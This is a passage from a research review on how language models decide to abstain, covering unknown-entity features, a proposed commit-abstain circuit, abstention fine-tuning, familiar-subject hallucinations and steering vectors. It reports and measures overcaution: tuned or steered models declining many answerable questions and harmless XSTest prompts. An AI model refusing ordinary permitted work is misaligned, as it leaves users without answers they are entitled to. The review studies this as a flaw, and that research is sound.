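A different feature, in the older Gemma 2B chat model, predicted wrong answers on questions that the model did not decline, with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on news reports stating that the cause of a fire was still under investigation, so it may represent something being unknown, regardless of who lacks the information.

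### Abstention as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) propose a more complete mechanism for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a stand-in for the model out of 30 million features and traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others on a given prompt. Because the stand-in only approximates the model, they checked their conclusions by changing features in the original model.

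One prompt asks which sport Michael Batkin plays. Without the chat format, Haiku continued a sentence about Batkin by naming pickleball. In the chat format, it apologised and said it had no record of a sports figure with that name. The proposed mechanism works as follows:

1. Features that are active on any chat prompt switch on a group of "can't answer" features, so the model abstains by default.
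2. Any name switches on "unknown name" features, which add to the push towards abstaining.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, switches on known-entity and known-answer features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

On this account, the model abstains unless something signals that it knows the answer, so it doesn't need a special detector for ignorance. When Lindsey and colleagues raised the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they lowered the same features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

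The mechanism can also fail. When Haiku was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model abstain. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the familiar name switched off the default even though the model did not know the answer. Without any suppression, the model abstained when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the paper's authors.

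The evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried with this method. They also had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to see interesting effects. Raising the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make the model abstain, although the account suggests it should at least push the model that way. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

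### Does the model use the unknown-entity feature?

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (October 2026) re-examined the features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. They first repeated the steering experiment on 400 questions about unknown names, and abstentions rose from 132 (33.0%) to 316 (79.0%).

The size of this effect depends heavily on how replies are scored. Ferrando and colleagues had counted abstentions by searching for stock phrases, such as a statement that the model lacks access to real-time information. Searching the same steered replies this way gives 369 abstentions, or 92.3%. Che and Li instead used a language model to sort replies into six categories, and they counted any reply that gave a real answer as an answer, however much it hedged. The two methods almost agree on replies produced without steering, at 130 and 132 abstentions, but steering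 probably produces some replies that apologise and then answer anyway. Che and Li's labels agreed well with those of two human annotators, so their figure of 79.0% is more credible.

They next compared the published steering with the feature's natural values. On 400 new questions about unknown names, the feature's median value was 4.8 and its maximum was 31.7, while the steering raises it to about 118. They set the feature to fixed values at the last token of the name and counted abstentions.

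| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Abstentions out of 400 | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 148 | 37.0 |
| 15.5, near the top of its usual range | 154 | 38.5 |
| 117.8, the level that steering reaches | 196 | 49.0 |

The 1.5-point rise at the natural value is within sampling error. Even the extreme value had less effect here than in the steering experiment, probably because the published method also changes the tokens after the name.

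To test whether the model relies on the feature, Che and Li paired questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones and exchanged the feature's values. "Installation" copies the value from the unknown name into the question about the known one. If the feature is enough to cause abstention, the model should then abstain as often as it does on unknown names. "Removal" copies the value the other way, and abstention should fall if the model depends on the feature. Both results are shares of the natural gap in abstention:

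installation = (known, edited − known, unedited) / (unknown, unedited − known, unedited)

removal = (unknown, unedited − unknown, edited) / (unknown, unedited − known, unedited)

A further test, "rescue", lowers abstention with an edit at an earlier layer, then restores the signal at a later layer and measures how much of the lost abstention returns.

They also ran these tests on difference-of-means directions for known and unknown names, in Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known names and 299 of 400 about unknown ones, a gap of 179. Installation raised abstentions on known names from 120 to 280, closing 89% of the gap. Removal lowered abstentions on unknown names only from 299 to 287, closing 7%. The last row below shows a set of features in Pythia-70M, a very small model, that track whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The gap in that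 row is in the model's preference between verb forms.

| Signal | Installation (%) | Removal (%) | Rescue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 7 | Not tested |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 20 | Not tested |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27 | 61 | 9 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89 | 7 | 26 |
| Singular–plural features, Pythia-70M | 95 | 95 | 88 |

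The evidence that the model relies on either entity feature is much weaker than the evidence for the grammar features. Another test also found little evidence of reliance on the known-entity feature. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used a common name instead of a rare alias for the same thing. Copying the whole activation from the common name into the question with the alias recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature's value recovered none.

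Che and Li conclude that a feature can track a concept and steer a behaviour without this showing that the model uses it. They are right, but their results don't prove that Gemma ignores the unknown-entity feature. With only 148 pairs, the 95% interval for installation runs from −10% to 34%. The exchanges also edit a single layer and token, so they can miss a signal spread over many layers and tokens. In a control experiment on prompts that told the model to refuse, removing a refusal direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

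Ferrando and colleagues ran an earlier, broader test of this kind. They altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction, and abstention fell sharply. This is some evidence that abstention relies on the direction, although such a broad change may also remove other information that lies along it.

The results for the ordinary directions are harder to interpret. In Llama, setting the direction to a natural value is nearly enough to cause abstention, but abstention barely depends on the direction, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, the direction is more necessary for abstention than sufficient to cause it. Whether a model is found to rely on a signal therefore depends on both the model and the test, even when the signal has the same name.

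### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that settle whether it answers. Just before a reply begins, the model gives every possible next token a score. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that usually open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and defined

margin = highest score of any other token − highest score among the 17

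A positive margin means that the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched the full reply 97.6% of the time.

They tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. The questions came from three datasets. The unanswerable ones either had no known answer or came with documents that lacked the necessary information. Judging by the margin, the models abstained on an average of 73% of unanswerable questions and 29% of answerable ones, a selectivity of about 43 points. The margin had an average AUROC of 0.81, so it separated the two groups better than chance but far from perfectly.

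The margin is a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and its MLP sublayers, which process one token at a time. To find the important ones, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate component a gate that could scale its output between zero and full strength. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate. The components whose gates resisted the pressure form the proposed circuit, which contains 5.2% of all components in the median model.

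Components labelled "commitment-promoting" tended to come earlier in the model than those labelled "abstention-promoting". The tendency to answer built up through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model went on to abstain. When the model correctly abstained, the tendency then fell sharply. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because a late correction is too weak to overcome the commitment already built up.

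The circuit's effect was tested by multiplying the output of each type of component. These are the average results on held-out questions when the outputs are tripled.

| Change | Abstention rate (%) | Over-abstention rate (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 32 | 38 |
| "Abstention" components tripled | 80 | 42 | 39 |
| "Commitment" components tripled | 58 | 21 | 37 |

Both changes affected how readily the models abstained, but selectivity hardly moved. Strengthening the late correction therefore produces blanket refusal, much as steering does.

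Removing components gives better evidence that the models rely on the circuit. Removing the "commitment" components lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for the same number of random components from outside the circuit. But it also switched about 32% of all decisions from abstaining to answering, and only 3% the other way. If these components promoted answering, removing them should have made the models answer less often.

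The labels probably explain this. The gates sort components by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, not by which way they push. In an example from the paper's appendix, a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as "abstention-promoting", although it pushes towards answering in both cases. By the same rule, a component that pushes towards abstaining, most strongly on unanswerable questions, would count as "commitment-promoting". It might be more accurate to say that the "commitment" components help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The idea of a weak late correction then has less support, although the pattern of the margin across layers doesn't depend on the labels.

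These removals also set a component's output to zero, which may never happen on a real question. Exchanging values that occur naturally, as Che and Li do, would test the circuit more strictly.

The circuit contains information that the models don't fully use when deciding whether to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components. The classifier was right about whether to abstain on 81% of questions, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and cut over-abstention from 32% to 13%. A classifier trained on random components outside the circuit also reached only 69%. But an existing method that reads the models' full activations reached 79%, so most of the information is available without finding the circuit first.

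The classifier was still about 7 points more accurate than the margin on two datasets it had not seen in training. All of these tests concern unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues did not study answerable questions that a model gets wrong, which R-Tuning and most later methods use to teach abstention.

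## Does abstention training reuse these internal signals, and which errors does it miss?

Abstention training probably relies at least partly on signals the model already has. It misses errors that come from associations the model has learned about a familiar subject, because those errors produce activations much like those of correct answers.

According to the reuse hypothesis, fine-tuning teaches a model to say "I don't know" in response to an internal signal that already separates known from unknown questions, rather than teaching it to detect its own ignorance. If so, learned abstention should generalize exactly as far as that signal does. Alternatively, the model may learn surface cues, such as which topics it usually gets wrong. Either mechanism would produce good results on the training subjects, so those results aren't evidence for one over the other.

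### What a tuned model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why a model might learn to abstain on unfamiliar questions in particular. If a training example asks for a fact the model knows, the model can reduce its loss by retrieving that fact. If it has nothing to retrieve, it can still reduce the loss by learning what responses to unfamiliar questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess", the single distribution of responses *P* that minimises

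Σ *L*(*P*, *s*ᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, *s*ᵢ is the target for example *i*, and *L* is the loss. *P* doesn't depend on the question. In supervised fine-tuning it is just the mix of targets among the unfamiliar examples, so if they all say "I don't know", that becomes the model's default.

Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on different versions of MMLU data. In one version, the target answers for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over options A to D. In another, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions moved towards the mix of answers it had been trained to give for unfamiliar questions.

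In one experiment on TriviaQA, a question counted as unfamiliar if more than six of twelve sampled answers were wrong. A model trained to say "I don't know" to these questions abstained more as test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" targets, but assigned regardless of familiarity, and its abstentions didn't track familiarity. The effect therefore depends on which questions are paired with "I don't know", not just on how many are.

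Reinforcement learning produced a similar default. Right answers scored +2 and wrong ones −3, so a blind guess among four options averaged −1.75. On unfamiliar questions, the model learned to guess when abstaining scored −3 and to abstain when it scored 0.

These results fit the reuse hypothesis but don't establish it. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the model could have recognised unfamiliar ones by their topic or wording. Kang and colleagues also note that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions but not partly familiar ones.

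### How much the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well surface cues predict whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer a question correctly. They used ParaRel, the dataset on which R-Tuning worked best, and made the predictions with a sentence encoder of only 22.7 million parameters. The encoder turns a question into a vector but holds few facts and has no access to LLaMA's activations. They then split the data again so that no domain appeared in both training and testing.

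| Basis for predicting LLaMA-3-8B's correctness | AUROC, same domains | AUROC, new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Question text alone | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA's activations | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA's token probabilities when told to answer in one word | 0.69 | 0.73 |

On familiar domains, the activations added little information beyond the question text. LLaMA answered most questions correctly in some ParaRel domains and few in others, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the domain. This shortcut mostly failed on new domains, where the activations were still somewhat useful.

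R-Tuning was less selective on new ParaRel subjects, which fits the same pattern, and an internal signal may account for more of the selectivity that remained. This is only a parallel, because Seo and colleagues did not test any abstention-tuned models.

Cheng and colleagues found that Llama-2 was more selective when trained on its own labels than on another model's. This doesn't show whether training reuses the model's internal signals either, because its own labels also reflect which topics it is weak on, and it could learn to use those topics as surface cues.

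The prompt can also act as a cue. Wang and colleagues found that abstention vanished without the instruction that allowed it. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports that models answering questions about images declined at substantially different rates under different instructions, even with the image and question held fixed. Their abstention therefore does not directly reflect whatever internal signal they may have. Further training could push refusals close to 100%, but in some replies the models both declined and attempted an answer.

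### Does the signal survive fine-tuning?

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence for reuse. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA made it much worse at admitting ignorance, but linear probes trained on the original model's activations could still separate answerable from unanswerable FalseQA questions when applied to the fine-tuned model. About 60 steps of refusal-aware instruction tuning then restored much of the abstention. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model was still aware of what it didn't know and had lost only the ability to express it. Li and Gu drew a similar conclusion from their ten training steps on one maths problem.

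The speed of the recovery is less impressive once over-abstention is counted. Shi and colleagues report F1 and selectivity for the three balanced parts of UnknownBench, so both rates follow from

abstention rate = F1 × (1 − selectivity) / [2 × (1 − F1)]

The table applies this formula to their main results.

| | Abstention / over-abstention after HotpotQA (%) | After refusal-aware tuning (%) | Change in selectivity (points) | Change in *d′* |
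|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 50 / 26 | 86 / 65 | 23 → 21 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| NEC | 24 / 10 | 98 / 89 | 14 → 9 | 0.6 → 0.8 |
| RefuNQ | 20 / 3 | 83 / 51 | 17 → 32 | 1.1 → 0.9 |

The tuning mainly made the model more willing to decline. On NEC, the tuned model declined 89% of the questions it should have answered. The probes show that a usable signal remained after the HotpotQA training, but refusal-aware tuning made little use of it.

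Shi and colleagues' method restores selected weights to their values from before the HotpotQA training, then adjusts them slightly. It reached a selectivity of 36 points on NEC, compared with 9 for refusal-aware tuning. This suggests that the original model had a better connection between signal and response, which the new training did not rebuild.

### Errors that look like knowledge

If abstention training depends on an internal signal, it should fail on errors the signal misses. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by separating two kinds of wrong answer.

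A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. It has plenty of information about Obama, and his name often appears near "Chicago" in its training text, so the error comes from a real association. If the same model says that an obscure person named Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, the answer probably has little to do with her name.

To tell such cases apart, Cheang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They then repeated each question while blocking attention from the person's name, so that later tokens could not draw on it. They measured the resulting change in the model's predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

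JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

where *P* and *Q* are the distributions over the next token before and after blocking, *M* is their average, and KL is the same kind of divergence that Li and Gu's training minimises. A value of zero means that blocking the name changed nothing.

A wrong answer counted as an "associated hallucination" (below, a familiar-subject error) if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as an "unassociated hallucination" (an unfamiliar-subject error) otherwise. Of 12,293 answers from LLaMA, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were familiar-subject errors and 7,381 were unfamiliar-subject errors. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Many correct answers must also fall below it, so some unfamiliar-subject errors may rely on the subject too.

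Cheang and colleagues next tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC scores for LLaMA.

| Signal | Unfamiliar-subject errors | Familiar-subject errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activation at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
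| Popularity of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every signal worked well on errors about unfamiliar subjects and poorly on errors about familiar ones. The researchers acknowledge that part of the attention result follows from how they labelled the errors, but that can't explain the whole pattern. They conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether what it recalls is true. This fits the earlier case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited a paper to Andrej Karpathy.

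### Training on one kind of error and testing on the other

Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to abstain. They trained one version to express ignorance on 1,000 unfamiliar-subject errors and to give the original answer on 1,000 correct facts. Another version learned from 1,000 familiar-subject errors and 1,000 correct facts. They tested on 200 new questions of each kind.

| Errors used in training | Abstention on unfamiliar-subject errors (%) | Abstention on familiar-subject errors (%) |
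|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar-subject | 82 | 28 |
| Familiar-subject | 23.5 | 33 |

The model in the first row abstained on 28% of familiar-subject errors, but it also abstained on 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Subtracting this over-abstention rate gives a selectivity of about 52 points on unfamiliar-subject errors and −1.5 points on familiar-subject errors. With 200 questions in each group, the second figure could easily be a few points above or below zero. As far as this test can show, the model's abstention on familiar-subject errors was entirely blanket refusal, not partial transfer.

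Training directly on errors about familiar subjects barely helped. The trained model abstained on 33% of new errors of that kind, 5 points more than the model that had never trained on them, and the difference could be due to chance.

These results are consistent with the reuse hypothesis's prediction of which errors abstention training will miss. They also suggest that the signal sets an upper limit that training may not reach. Under the normal model used earlier, the last-token probe's AUROC of 0.93 on unfamiliar-subject errors corresponds to a *d′* of about 2.1. The tuned model's *d′* was about 1.5, although both learned from 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct facts.

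The missed errors are more common for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues sorted the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia views. In the least popular group, 1% of LLaMA's answers were familiar-subject errors and 94% were unfamiliar-subject errors. In the most popular group, 14% were familiar-subject errors, 34% were unfamiliar-subject errors and 52% were correct. Most errors about popular people were still unfamiliar-subject errors, so "familiar" describes how the model reached its answer, not just how famous the person is.

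For questions about popular people, abstention training would raise familiar-subject errors from 29% of all wrong answers to about 62%. This assumes that the model trained on unfamiliar-subject errors would have the same abstention rates on these questions as in the whole test. Out of 100 such questions, it would still give about 10 familiar-subject errors and 6 unfamiliar-subject ones, and it would lose about 15 of its 52 correct answers.

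The experiment covers four facts about people and two base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers tuned the models for one pass through the data, using LoRA on a compressed copy of the weights. Mistral showed similar patterns, but larger models or longer training might do better.

Another kind of measurement might catch some of the errors that activations miss. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, study wrong answers that a model gives confidently and repeatedly. They add random noise to the vectors that represent the question and measure the effect on the gradient of the loss, with the model's own answer as the target. The score is

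*S* = ‖**g**‖ × [1 − cos(**g**, **g′**)]

where **g** is the gradient without noise and **g′** is the gradient with it. Their idea is that a well-supported fact should be stable under noise, while a memorised error should be brittle. They report that this score detects confident errors better than methods based on entropy or activations.

If that result holds, the model's weights do contain information that separates these errors from facts. But computing the score requires gradients and a perturbed copy of the question, and the model has neither while it answers. It might therefore be hard to fine-tune the model to say "I don't know" based on that information. Liew and colleagues also define their errors by confidence, not by reliance on the subject, so these errors may overlap only partly with familiar-subject errors.

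### Is "I don't know" part of a general habit of declining?

Abstention training might also reuse the mechanisms a model already has for refusing requests, which are different from a signal of ignorance. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked for overlap between abstention and safety refusals. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, along with a version of each tuned with CRaFT and then FalseReject, a method that trains models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

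Their dataset has 213 groups of four similar questions. One group asks how to find these phone numbers:

| | Should decline | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A resident of the user's building | The building's management office |

Son and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for each row and measured the cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the layer where the directions were most similar, the cosine was 0.71 to 0.79 in the original models and 0.70 to 0.75 in the tuned ones. This agrees with the shared component that Itai and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B.

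Son and colleagues found a less symmetrical overlap when they tested probes. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge questions, but one trained on the knowledge questions was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety questions, where chance is 50%. The researchers take this to mean that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while abstention depends more on something specific to knowledge. Some of the gap might instead come from the probes' cut-offs, since a probe's accuracy depends on its cut-off as well as its direction.

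Tuning left both patterns almost unchanged, so CRaFT doesn't seem to have built a new direction for abstention. This is consistent with reuse of existing signals, but the dataset makes it a weak test. Son and colleagues kept only groups of questions on which all six models declined and answered as intended. Tuning hadn't changed the decision on any of these questions, so they can't show what happens inside a model when it starts to decline a question it used to answer. The knowledge questions also concern fictional or unverifiable things rather than real facts the model lacks.

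The shared direction may represent a decision to decline rather than ignorance, since in the final layer of the tuned Llama it raises the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowers those of "yes" and "sure". The model may also make little use of this direction, as Che and Li cautioned about the entity features.

The models' behaviour after CRaFT alone also suggests overlap. Son and colleagues tested them on the safe half of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that can trigger needless safety refusals. Llama declined 60% of them, up from 26% before tuning, and Qwen declined 55%, up from 35%, while Gemma's rate fell from 83% to 69%. FalseReject then reduced the rate to 15% for Llama, 18% for Qwen and 32% for Gemma. It also reduced abstention on TriviaQA from 40% to 30% of all questions for Llama and from 37% to 24% for Gemma, but hardly at all for Qwen.

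In two of the three models, training to admit ignorance also increased refusals of harmless requests. A lower threshold for declining anything would cause this, but a better connection to a signal of missing knowledge wouldn't obviously do so.

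## How far does a steering vector built from a few contrasts generalize?

Researchers can build a steering vector for abstention from a few dozen pairs of questions, and some of these vectors still work under new instructions or on a similar dataset. But a vector that makes a model abstain more on unanswerable questions usually makes it abstain more on answerable ones too. Tests on new data have rarely included answerable questions hard enough to reveal this.

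### Choosing the contrast, the layer and the strength

A steering vector is usually built from *r*, the difference between the average activations on prompts that call for abstention and on prompts that don't. Dividing *r* by its length gives the vector *v*. Steering then replaces each activation *h* at the chosen layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* is the strength.

Finding a layer and strength that work takes trial and error. Itai and colleagues tried strengths from 2 to 32 at nearly every layer of Qwen3-4B. Steering in the early layers often garbled the text, and so did the highest strength at some later layers. A strength that suits one model may not suit another. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports working values of 15 for Gemma 2 2B, 5 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 1 for Llama 3.2 1B.

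The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Some researchers contrast types of question, such as questions about real names and questions about invented ones. The resulting vector may reflect how the model represents that difference but not what makes it abstain. Others contrast behaviours, subtracting the model's average activation on questions it answered from its average on questions it declined. That vector should affect abstention, but it may reflect a general tendency to decline that has little to do with whether the model can answer correctly.

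### Why a constant push mostly lowers the threshold

A simple model shows the main limit of steering. Suppose that a language model computes an abstention score from its activation,

*s* = *w*·*h*

and abstains if *s* exceeds a threshold *τ*. The vector *w* represents how the later layers use the activation. After steering, the score is

*w*·(*h* + *αv*) = *s* + *α*(*w*·*v*)

The added term is the same for every question, so steering has the same effect as lowering the threshold from *τ* to *τ* − *α*(*w*·*v*). The ranking of questions by score doesn't change. AUROC and *d′* therefore stay the same, and abstention rises on both known and unknown questions.

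Suppose scores average 0 on known questions and 2 on unknown ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the threshold is 1.5.

| Added to every score | Abstention rate (%) | Over-abstention rate (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 7 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 16 | 68 |
| 1 | 93 | 31 | 62 |
| 2 | 99 | 69 | 30 |

A small push helps here because the original threshold was slightly too high. If known and unknown questions are equally common, a larger push prevents more right answers than wrong ones. The last row shows the effect of adding the whole difference *r* without rescaling it. Since *w*·*r* is the gap between the two groups' average scores, this gives the average known question the score that the average unknown question had before. The model then declines known questions as often as it used to decline unknown ones.

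Selecting a vector for its strength can add to the problem. Lavi and colleagues kept the direction that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable". This criterion favors a strong effect, whether or not the effect is selective.

### Where the simple model breaks down

Real models are nonlinear, and their later layers rescale and process the activation in ways that depend on the question, so the same vector can have different effects on different questions. When Che and Li steered Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity feature, 197 of 400 replies changed from answers to abstentions, but 13 changed from abstentions to answers. In the simple model, adding the same vector to every question could not cause changes in both directions.

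Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found much larger differences between inputs. They built vectors for 40 behaviours, including sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards, and tested them on multiple-choice questions with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each input, they measured how fast the desired answer's score rose relative to the other answer's as they increased the vector's strength. For several behaviours, the vector lowered the desired answer's relative score on almost half of the inputs. Some of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though they had balanced the labels when they built the vectors.

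They also tested the vectors under instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt tended to work well under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though their effect was weaker on average. The vectors generalized best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for abstention, because developers most need steering where the model doesn't abstain by itself.

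Some of this unreliability is predictable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and computed

agreement = average of cos(*r*ᵢ, *r*)

where *r*ᵢ is the difference in activations for one pair of prompts and *r* is the average difference. Vectors worked more reliably when agreement was high, meaning that the individual pairs pointed in similar directions. They also worked better when the two sets of activations overlapped little along the vector. For most behaviours, about 150 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with a vector built from 500 pairs.

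A researcher could run both checks on an abstention vector before using it. The checks predict whether the vector will make the model abstain, but not whether the model will abstain only when it should. Braun recorded activations after adding the desired or undesired answer to the prompt, so the contrasts include the behaviour itself. Separation between answerable and unanswerable questions, measured before the model replies, might predict steering less well.

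A steering vector could improve selectivity if it happened to affect unknown questions more than known ones, but nothing in the standard recipe makes this likely. Steering a model throughout its reasoning could also improve selectivity, because the vector may lead the model to check a question more carefully. In an example from Itai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B confidently gave a date for an unspecified bill about the Pledge of Allegiance. With the ambiguity vector added, it reasoned that there had been several such laws and asked which one the user meant.

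### Letting a probe decide when to steer

Conditional steering avoids the threshold problem by adding the vector only to some questions. The activation becomes

*h* + *αgv*

where *g* is 1 if a probe classifies the question as unanswerable and 0 otherwise. The push is no longer constant, so it can change the ranking of questions.

In the earlier example, suppose a probe flags 90% of unknown questions and 10% of known ones, and the vector always makes the model abstain on the questions the probe flags. If the probe's errors are independent of the model's, the abstention rate rises to 97% and the over-abstention rate to 16%. Steering every question gave only 84% abstention at the same over-abstention rate. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the probe and the model use the same activations and are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

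Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, propose conditional steering for ambiguous questions. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, with a probe that reads only three neurons (individual numbers in an activation) in Llama and one in each of the other models. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, most of which are clear, the probe wrongly flagged between 1.5% and 11.3% as ambiguous, depending on the model and the training data. Conditional steering could therefore add at most that much over-abstention on such questions.

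Conditional steering still depends on generalization, because the probe now has to work on new questions. If the probe does, a system could skip the vector and print a fixed admission of ignorance whenever the probe flags a question. The vector is still useful if it produces a more specific reply, such as a request for the missing detail.

### Sixty-four pairs that differ in one slot

Itai and colleagues tried to keep accidental differences between prompts out of their vectors by building pairs of questions from the same template. They used Kimi-K3, a large open model, to replace or sometimes remove one phrase in each question.

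| Kind | Should abstain | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |

Each vector was computed from 64 pairs and tested on 128 others. Qwen3-4B answered every test question three times, and another model judged whether each reply was an abstention.

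Adding either vector at some middle layers raised both abstention and over-abstention, and even at moderate strengths the model abstained too much. Subtracting a vector lowered abstention. Random vectors of the same length had no clear effect, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just its length. The results were nearly the same whether or not the model reasoned before answering.

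For comparison, the researchers also built vectors from separately sourced questions, such as a set about a fictional world contrasted with ordinary search queries. The vectors built from matched pairs had stronger effects at the same steering strength. This supports careful matching, but the comparison favours the matched vectors because all the test questions came from matched pairs too. The matched vectors also raised both abstention and over-abstention more, so a stronger effect did not mean a more selective one.

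The vectors for ambiguity and missing knowledge also changed the answers to each other's questions. When asked who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country, Qwen3-4B normally answered that no such country exists. With the ambiguity vector subtracted, it credited the novelist Stephen R. Donaldson. Yet the most effective versions of the two vectors pointed in mostly different directions. Their cosine was 0.16, about eight times the typical value for random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions.

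In the simple model, both results can be true. Steering depends on *w*·*v*, the part of a vector that affects the abstention score. If two vectors each had a cosine of 0.4 with *w* and shared nothing else, the cosine between them would be only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, yet each would still push the model towards abstaining on any question. Transfer between kinds of unanswerable question may therefore come from a shared push towards declining, not a shared ability to recognise what makes a question unanswerable. The same push can affect safety refusals, so steering for abstention may change how a model handles harmful requests.

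This experiment doesn't show how far the vectors generalize. The test questions were new, but Kimi-K3 built them from the same sources and by the same procedure as the questions used to make the vectors. Itai and colleagues say that generalization beyond this distribution remains untested.

### Moving the vector to a new dataset

Zhang, Duan and colleagues transferred their vectors between two datasets. AmbigQA contains search queries with several possible meanings, and SituatedQA contains questions whose answers depend on a time or place. They built each vector from 100 ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained and 100 clear ones. They tested each on 500 ambiguous questions that the model had answered, so the abstention rate before steering was zero.

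When built and tested on the same dataset, the full vector made models abstain on 54% to 93% of these questions. The researchers tested transfer between datasets only with a reduced vector, which changes the few neurons that the probe reads. On SituatedQA, the reduced vector built from AmbigQA made Llama 3.1 8B abstain on 50% of questions, about the same as the one built from SituatedQA itself.

Almost nothing was lost in this transfer, but the shift was mild. Both datasets contain questions that need a missing detail, and the reduced vector changes the same three neurons for both. Zhang, Duan and colleagues didn't report how often the steered model declined clear questions. They relied on the probe to prevent such refusals, but the probe may partly detect length, because the clear version of a question is usually longer, with an added date, place or other detail. TriviaQA questions are often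 long and detailed too, so the low false-alarm rate there doesn't rule this out.

### New instructions and new kinds of visual question

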